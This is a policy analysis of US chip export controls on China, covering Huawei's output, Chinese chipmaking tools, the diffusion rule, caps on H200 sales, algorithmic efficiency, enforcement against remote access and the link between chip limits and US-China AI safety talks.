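DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In December 2025, the company again named computing power as a limit in the technical paper for its V3.2 model. It had tried to train another model, R2, on Huawei's chips, but could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's.

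The shortage may matter more for serving users than for building models. DeepSeek restricted access to its service in early 2025, presumably because it lacked the chips to meet demand, and a Tencent executive warned that scarcity could slow the adoption of AI. But media reports suggested that up to 80 per cent of China's AI chips were unused. Miller suspects that badly run state companies had bought many of them for political reasons. A national count of chips can therefore overstate how many China's best developers can use.

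### Huawei and Nvidia in 2026

Epoch AI's 2026 estimates convert each company's output into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a chip that first shipped in 2022.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Total computing power, in H100 equivalents | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Chips compared | Ascend 950DT | B300 |
| Peak speed at 4-bit precision | 2 petaflops | 13.5 petaflops |
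| Memory bandwidth | 4 terabytes per second | 8 terabytes per second |

Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia this year. That is close to what McGuire forecast using assumptions deliberately generous to Huawei.

Memory is the main bottleneck. Epoch estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use high-bandwidth memory made in China. Another 750,000 use slower memory, and the rest depend on foreign high-bandwidth memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. The stockpile should run out this year. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

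Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by linking more of them together. Its newest system is due to connect 8,192, while Nvidia's current racks connect 72. Epoch considers this Huawei's most competitive area, but data sent between distant chips can run into congestion. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how well the system works.

In September 2026 Huawei announced a faster schedule for its next chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) took the new schedule into account and still expected Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030. Their forecast depends on assumptions about Chinese memory production, but the gap is wide enough that a moderate error would not close it.

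Huawei executive Eric Xu, however, says the company's Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese suppliers to take nearly all of that market. But Washington and Beijing have both kept Nvidia's best chips out of China, so Huawei can lead the market while its customers remain short of computing power.

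### Replacing foreign machines

Sheehan expected the controls to still hurt China four to ten years after the rules, from October 2026 to October 2032, but he thought China would begin to find other sources of equipment and components in that period. He expected much of the help to come from foreign companies that redesigned their products without American parts and so escaped US rules. Some in the industry thought a factory free of American restrictions would take four to six years to build.

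Sheehan had in mind the precedent of US restrictions on satellite exports. After Washington imposed them, the American share of global satellite exports fell from 73 per cent in 1995 to 25 per cent a decade later.

China has indeed started to replace American machines, but mostly with its own. Chinese-made equipment accounted for about 35 per cent of the tools installed in the country's chip factories in 2025, up from about 25 per cent a year earlier, according to Wang (2026), in *Chinese chip tools reach 35% of equipment installed at local fabs*. Its share of spending on new equipment is lower, at about 23 per cent, according to a Korean press report, 이 (2026), in *中 반도체 공장, 장비 3대 중 1대 '메이드 인 차이나'*. Foreign toolmakers still receive the rest.

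Progress also varies greatly by type of machine. Hanna Dohmen and Jacob Feldgoise of CSET tracked world market shares in *Inside Beijing’s Chipmaking Offensive, One Year On* (2026). In 2025 Chinese firms had 10.2 per cent of the market for etching and cleaning tools and 9.8 per cent for deposition tools, which lay down thin films. In lithography they had 0.2 per cent. Chinese scientists in Shenzhen have reportedly built an experimental extreme ultraviolet lithography machine with help from former ASML engineers and parts from old ASML equipment. Epoch does not expect such machines to affect production until after 2030.

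Components, Sheehan's third layer, are still a problem. Li (2026) reported in November, in *China's chip equipment makers ride record AI orders into 2027*, that Chinese toolmakers have record orders running into 2027 but that late deliveries of parts could delay their sales. The controls may not be the only reason for the delays, since demand for AI equipment is high everywhere. Servicing has been easier to replace. Chinese firms reportedly now make spare parts for machines that Lam Research, an American toolmaker, can no longer maintain (MyInd, *China pushes chip self-reliance with 50% domestic equipment rule*).

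Foreign toolmakers have had less reason to remove American parts than Sheehan expected, because Japan and the Netherlands adopted controls soon after the United States did. But their rules are narrower. Japan requires licences for 23 types of technology and does not name China as a country of concern, according to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of Western controls on technology for the Soviet bloc, found that the list of controlled goods kept growing, which weakened enforcement and encouraged member countries to defect. The same could happen with the chip controls if Washington keeps asking its allies for more restrictions.

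### Would China have done it anyway?

Sujai Shivakumar, Charles Wessner and Thomas Howell make the best case that the controls have backfired, in CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. Beijing had wanted its own chip industry for decades. From 2014 it put an estimated $150 billion into the effort and aimed to supply 70 per cent of the country's chips by 2025, but reached only about 30 per cent. Chinese chipmakers did not want inferior domestic tools, which had just 10 to 15 per cent of the market before the controls. Once the chipmakers feared losing their foreign suppliers, they started buying Chinese tools, as the government had long wanted.

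That argument explains the change in customers' behaviour well, but government pressure was a cause as well as fear. In 2025 Beijing began requiring chipmakers to show that at least half the equipment in any new or expanded factory would be Chinese, according to SiliconANGLE's *China targets semiconductor self-sufficiency with ‘50% rule’ imposed on local chipmakers* (2025). The jump from 25 to 35 per cent came in the same year. Nobody can say how much of that jump Beijing would have ordered without the American controls, though it had been setting ambitious targets long before they were imposed.

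Many of China's gains in replacing foreign chipmaking machines are in older production. Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, reportedly supplies 60 per cent of the furnaces on SMIC's 28-nanometre lines, which make chips far less advanced than those the October 2022 rules targeted. American restrictions did not directly force that change. China has made the least progress in lithography, where it has the most reason to want its own machines, so a strong incentive has not been enough.

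McGuire argues the opposite, that the controls are working. He says China matches or surpasses the United States in talent, data and electricity, and that computing power is the one large American advantage. The figures for Huawei support him. But he seems to have underestimated how much Beijing wants independence, even if it sets Chinese AI companies back somewhat. He thought Beijing's refusal to let companies buy Nvidia's H20 was almost certainly a tactic to obtain better chips, but when Washington offered the stronger H200, Beijing kept most of those out too.

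That also weakens the old Treasury position. If Beijing will turn down good American chips to protect its own industry, Washington cannot easily restore the dependence that was supposed to give it leverage. Washington may have had more leverage in 2021, and the controls probably helped to destroy it, but Chinese policy was already working against it.

### Costs to American firms

ITIF (2023), a Washington think tank, warned that lost sales would leave American chip companies with less to spend on research while Chinese rivals grew large enough to cut their prices. ITIF (2025) pointed to the $5.5 billion loss Nvidia reported after the H20 restriction of April 2025 as an example.

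The damage to Nvidia, though, has been small compared with its growth. Before the controls, it earned 20 to 25 per cent of its revenue in China. By the autumn of 2026, its data-centre business was thriving with hardly any sales to Chinese buyers, and buyers elsewhere wanted more chips than it could supply. Chivvis and Hsia call the industry's warnings "dubious" for much the same reason.

American toolmakers have more to fear. Many were still selling more to China in 2025 because its industry was expanding so fast, but they told CSIS that sales would have grown much more if Chinese factories had not been designing out their machines. Those customers may not come back. The Chinese toolmakers replacing them are also growing. Nine of China's ten listed toolmakers increased revenue by between 13.9 and 49.1 per cent in the first half of 2026, but most did not improve their gross margins, according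 to Hsiao (2026), in *China's chip-tool makers are winning share and paying for it in margins*.

### After 2032

Sheehan made no firm prediction beyond ten years. He thought Chinese chip designers, factories and toolmakers might collapse under the restrictions or emerge strong and "fully untethered from U.S. controls".

Even the current size of China's advanced chip production is uncertain. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres or below by the end of 2025. Sources quoted in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) put national output below 20,000 wafers a month. They described a plan to reach 100,000 within one or two years, and some spoke of adding another 500,000 by 2030.

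Goldman Sachs is much more cautious. It expects China to produce 410,000 advanced wafers a month in 2035 and to need 619,000, according to Financial News (2026). Thirteen years after the controls began, China would still be short of 34 per cent of the advanced wafers it needed, down from 92 per cent in 2025. Goldman's growth rate implies that China produced only about 9,000 wafers a month in 2025, a fifth of SemiAnalysis's figure for capacity.

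## Limits on computing power as a way to govern AI

Chinese chip factories will probably fall short of demand for years, so the US government can still influence how much computing power Chinese companies buy or rent. American officials and analysts want to use that influence to keep advanced AI from China's military, keep American companies ahead, make data centres in other countries meet security conditions, and gain something to bargain with, including in talks on AI safety.

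A rule that serves one of these aims can harm another. If Washington holds back chips until Beijing makes a concession, it gains leverage, but it must eventually release the chips, which narrows the American lead. A Carnegie Endowment article from May 2026 suggested that Washington might have had reasons to leave Chinese technology companies' access to rented cloud computing unregulated. That access let officials see what the companies were doing, kept customers for American firms and preserved the threat of cutting the companies off later. With the November 2026 rule on remote access, Washington gave up some of that visibility to protect its lead.

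The same rule also distinguishes the military threat from commercial competition. It exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses products or videos for users, because BIS does not think they pose the same danger. The exemption makes more sense if the aim is to deny China military AI than if it is to hold back Chinese technology companies generally, since recommendation is a large part of ByteDance's business.

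### What the AI diffusion rule required

The Biden administration tried to serve most of these aims with a single regulation, the AI diffusion rule, published in January 2025 and due to take effect on 15 May. A week before that date, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) described the rule in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* as a compromise between controlling a dangerous technology, promoting American products and gaining leverage over other governments.

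The rule divided countries into three groups. A few close allies could buy chips almost freely. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia, remained barred. Most countries fell into a middle group, where ordinary purchases were allowed but large ones required a licence or were subject to a cap. The caps were measured in Nvidia H100 equivalents.

Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy thought this structure was sound but several details were wrong. Their replacement would have kept the groups and changed the terms.

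| | Diffusion rule | Proposed replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Countries with almost no restrictions | A small set of close allies | Add Israel, Switzerland, Iceland and the whole EU |
| Licence-free purchases per company per year, middle group | About 1,700 H100s | About 300, doubling annually for three years |
| Cap for each middle-group country, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 H100s, or 100,000 with a government agreement | A higher cap for India |
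| Share of a trusted US cloud company's AI computing power in one middle-group country | 7 per cent | No limit for a single country |
| Share in the whole middle group | 25 per cent | Keep an overall limit |

They wanted the lower licence-free threshold because a buyer could set up several shell companies and buy 1,700 chips through each. They also wanted the US government to tell middle-group countries openly that they could earn a place among the favoured allies.

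To exceed the caps, data-centre operators had to meet strict security standards and report regularly to the US government. Even then, they could not build the very largest data centres in much of the world. The rule also covered model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone who steals them can use to run it. Companies could not store a model's weights in embargoed countries if it had been trained on a very large cluster. In 2026, after the rule had ended, the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, according to the American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*.

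Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy considered three alternatives and thought each would be worse. An American monopoly would cut companies off from electricity in countries such as Canada and Norway, and might lead Japan and the Netherlands to drop their own controls on chipmaking equipment. Repeal without a replacement would let smuggling to China through third countries continue. Separate deals with dozens of governments would overwhelm the four agencies that review export licences.

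Events have mostly supported Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy. President Trump promised Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates millions of chips in May 2025, but the first approvals took six months and covered only 35,000. The two had also warned that if Washington restricted one set of countries, smugglers would move to another, perhaps in Latin America. Eighteen months later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) imposed licences on four South-East Asian countries and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion to China. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the diffusion rule at the same time and noted that officials had never enforced it. A cap of 50,000 H100s would probably have slowed Malaysia's data-centre boom, though American cloud companies with trusted status could have exceeded it.

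### How many H200s would be too many

After Trump approved H200 sales to China, Jake Sullivan called the decision "nuts". Phillips-Robins (2025) was calmer in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*. He saw little strategic logic in the decision and expected it to make allies less willing to restrict their own sales, but he argued that the number of chips mattered far more than the chip model.

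He cited the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, which estimated that China would buy more than 2 million H200s in a year if nobody limited the sales. Those purchases would reduce the American advantage in installed computing power from more than 10 to 1 to between 5 to 1 and 1.2 to 1. Selling only a couple of hundred thousand chips would leave most of the advantage in place, and many of them would only replace chips that Chinese developers would otherwise smuggle or rent. Washington could also release the chips slowly and ask for something in return each time, such as shipments of rare earths.

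Phillips-Robins was right that sales would be slow, but they were slow mainly because Beijing kept most of the chips out. Washington reportedly issued licences for about a million chips, and even the cap in the January 2026 rule could allow as many as 2 million. His argument therefore depended on a firmer limit than Washington had set.

### A cap on the total

In April 2026, Phillips-Robins and a Carnegie colleague, Noah Tan, proposed a firmer limit in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. They take it as given that the Trump administration wants to sell chips to China, and ask how it could do so while keeping a fixed lead in total compute. Under their plan, American companies could sell China chips about as good as the best that Chinese companies make in large numbers, and Washington would cap the quantity so that the United States kept a lead of about 8 or 9 to 1. They estimate that the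 current lead is between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1.

Both parts are necessary because a buyer can make up for weaker chips by ordering more. The H200 has about 32 per cent more processing power than Huawei's 910C, so about 132,000 chips as powerful as the 910C would match 100,000 H200s. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the average Nvidia chip made in 2026 has about as much processing power as four H100s, so a company barred from buying 100,000 of these newer chips could get the same total from about 400,000 H100s.

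The effect of a cap depends on how many chips China already has. At the top of the Institute for Progress's range, 2 million H200s would cut the American lead from 10:1 to 5:1. That would double China's stock, so the current stock must be worth roughly 2 million H200s, and the American stock roughly 20 million. The table keeps the American figure fixed and shows how many chips China could import before the lead fell to 8:1.

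| Actual US lead | China's stock, in H200s | H200s allowed | Chips of 910C standard allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 1 | 2.2 million | 280,000 | 370,000 |
| 10 to 1 | 2 million | 500,000 | 660,000 |
| 12 to 1 | 1.7 million | 830,000 | 1.1 million |

At the middle estimate, the cap allows a quarter of the 2 million chips that the January rule might permit. The cap also depends heavily on how the lead is measured. All three leads in the table fall within the range that Phillips-Robins and Tan consider likely, yet the highest permits three times as many sales as the lowest. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China committee, wants to stop sales whenever the lead drops below 10 to 1, and wants the intelligence agencies to estimate the lead once a year. Phillips-Robins and Tan object that one wrong estimate would then affect a whole year's orders, and the chips would remain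 in use for several years after that.

Deciding which computing power to count is also difficult. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares American computing power with all the computing power available to Chinese firms. It estimates that the American lead would be only about 6 to 1 in 2027 without strict enforcement against smuggling and remote access. By that measure, the United States is already below the proposed ratio and, under the proposal, should sell China nothing.

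Capping the ratio also does little to deny China military AI. If the American stock doubled to 40 million H200s, an 8 to 1 cap would let China's grow to 5 million. American companies would keep the same relative lead, but the Chinese military could draw on twice as much computing power. The plan is a good way to limit the damage from selling chips, but it would not adequately replace controls aimed at the military.

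### How near transformative AI is

People who want much tighter controls usually expect AI to become far more powerful soon. Sullivan and Tal Feldman argued in Foreign Affairs in January 2026 that if superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, is within reach, Washington should tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain. David Feith of the Hudson Institute adds that the American advantage is growing. By his figures, Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. If AI systems can soon design better successors by themselves, a lead of a few months at the right moment might become permanent, and the revenue from selling chips would come nowhere near justifying the sales.

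Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) accepts much of this reasoning but starts from the opposite premise. Its author thought in February that AI had "hit a wall" and that future gains would come from useful applications. If so, strict controls would make American companies lose the top end of the world's largest chip market to Chinese suppliers. The article mentions Zhipu, a Chinese developer whose GLM-5 model ran on Chinese chips and could code about as well as American models.

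The premise that AI progress had plateaued was wrong. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows that the best score on a broad index of AI abilities rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. Progress has continued since. In December 2026 Anthropic published results for an unreleased model that did considerably better than its strongest public one, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Jensen Huang's case for selling chips to China does not depend on a plateau. He regards AI that improves itself as another ordinary step, and thinks tighter controls would speed up China's move to its own chips, though Beijing seems set on that move anyway.

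Rapid progress does not prove that the leader will pull away for good. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but that AI cannot yet develop its own successor without people. The most useful evidence would be the gap between the best American and Chinese models as American laboratories automate more of their research. The case for tight controls becomes much stronger if that gap keeps widening, but a temporary lead is worth less if Chinese developers stay a constant number of months behind.

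### What efficiency does to a limit

Better algorithms are very quickly reducing the need for chips, and critics of hardware limits argue that they can replace chips. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* cites DeepSeek's R1 as a model that came close to OpenAI's o1 in reasoning without the chips that Washington had restricted. However, DeepSeek probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before the October 2023 rules, which weakens the example.

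Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured it by placing 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

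A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would then reach any given level of capability about 15 months after the leader, and one with a fifth would reach it about 11 months after. On these figures, selling China enough chips to cut a tenfold US lead in compute to fivefold would bring Chinese models forward by four to five months. The Americans would stay ahead, since they use better algorithms too, but nobody could keep China below a fixed level of capability for long.

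The estimate is very uncertain. It rests on three families of four models each, and the plausible range runs from no improvement to a factor of 50 a year. Ho and colleagues also assume that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new methods help large runs much more than small ones. If so, efficiency gains favour whoever has the most chips, and a compute limit stays effective for longer.

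Anthropic supplied new evidence in December 2026. Its co-founder and chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's record of progress in the first stage of training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). On the same day, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. He credited much of the recent improvement in AI to better algorithms, according to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報.

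An H200 can perform nearly 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If a developer gets 40 per cent of that speed in practice, the 10,000 H200s that ByteDance had received by August could perform 10^26 operations in less than ten months. The 760 or so chips that reach the threshold in the November 2026 rule would need about ten years. But if training efficiency improves sixfold a year, those 760 chips could train an equally good model in under two years after one year of progress, and in less than four months after two. BIS would have to keep lowering its threshold to have the same effect.

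Chips still matter a great deal for finding better algorithms, because researchers have to test their ideas. Phillips-Robins notes that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for research. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses a model in which software progress depends on research compute raised to the power of 0.45. In that model, a laboratory with equally good researchers but a tenth of the compute would improve its software only about 35 per cent as fast. Anthropic's spending on compute is consistent with this. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts it at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

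Efficiency gains undermine a limit on single training runs much more than a limit on a country's total compute. AI companies could reduce the uncertainty by publishing how much compute each new method saves in training runs of different sizes. It would also help to know how much compute Chinese developers used to match particular American models, and when they did so.

### Whether Washington can police rented computers

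A cap on total compute fails if Chinese companies can rent the computing power they cannot buy. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar welcomed the November rule as "an important step". BIS can now threaten import restrictions and harder access to chips for countries that tolerate evasion. Foreign operators also cannot escape the rule by building American chips into a larger foreign-made system.

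Enforcement will still be difficult. Exporters break the data-centre rule only if they know who will use the chips, and customers can use subsidiaries to conceal their identity. An operator might also stay below the threshold by dividing Chinese customers among separate sites, though Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether BIS would count them together. BIS also has few tools to stop companies operating data centres inside the United States from renting out their computing power, because selling chips to them is not an export, even if they have a foreign parent.

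Rhodium's scenarios suggest that enforcement would make a large difference at first. Strictly policing smuggling and remote access, and ending H200 licences, would double the American lead in 2027 from 6:1 to 12:1. By 2030, Chinese chip production would matter at least as much as enforcement. The lead could reach 17:1 if China's chipmakers did badly, but would fall to 5:1 if they did well. If Trump instead let Chinese companies rent computing power through large American cloud firms, Rhodium expects a lead of 5:1 or 3:1, depending on how well China's chipmakers did.

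The first real test comes in mid-February 2027, the licence deadline for existing data centres. BIS could make the result much easier to judge by publishing how much computing power it approves. Inspectors could also compare the electricity use and customer records of a few large Malaysian sites with what their operators declare.

### Chips and agreements on safety

Some people want chip limits to help slow AI development everywhere. Anthropic and many supporters of tight controls argue that the United States can safely slow its own laboratories only if China slows down too. Salib (2026) writes in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will never accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington should threaten to restrict trade to get a mutual one.

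Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, wants to keep AI safety separate from chip controls. He proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country makes its own systems safer out of self-interest and they exchange methods, such as tests for whether a model can help design a pathogen or evade human control. He would share a technique that made a model 25 per cent safer and 2 per cent more capable, even with an adversary. But he would not loosen chip controls in return for Chinese promises on safety, because he thinks safety work is too hard for a government that does it only as a concession. If Chinese officials want only that trade, he thinks the Americans should walk away.

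Sheehan's objection is persuasive for safety research, which outsiders cannot easily inspect and which a reluctant government could do badly on purpose. It has less force against a limit on the computing power each country uses, since inspectors can count chips whatever the other side's motives. Even such a limit is becoming harder to monitor. On the forum LessWrong, the user backslashN (2026) argued in *backslashN's Shortform* that Anthropic's disclosure was bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters, because small ones may soon be enough. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic was describing most of its models, and that the strongest might have used more computing power.

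Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based on a model's loss, which measures how well the model predicts text after the first stage of training. Laboratories would agree not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their systems well enough. These limits would account for better algorithms, but loss does not capture what a model learns in the later stage, when developers train it to solve problems and follow instructions. A foreign inspector would also need access to the model, which is much harder to get than a count of chips.

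Others think the controls themselves hinder cooperation on safety. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* warns that America's aggressive approach could wreck progress towards a global safety framework. Chinese suspicion is also an obstacle, but Sheehan and Zhuang (2026), in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, found that Chinese technology and policy circles were sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it, much like their American counterparts. Chinese researchers' monthly output of papers on the safety of advanced AI also rose by about 60 per cent between June 2025 and April 2026, according to figures from Concordia AI in the Jewish World Review.

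The controls have neither stopped the two governments from talking nor produced a binding agreement. The governments agreed to set up an AI dialogue after Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, complained that the leaders' September summit produced ceremony instead of action. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* reports that by November the governments were moving ahead with the dialogue and an emergency channel for AI incidents. BIS issued its remote-access rule that same month. Sheehan's approach will look sound if Chinese officials share testing methods while the restrictions remain in force, but if they ask for chips first, the remaining options will be Salib's threats or no agreement.
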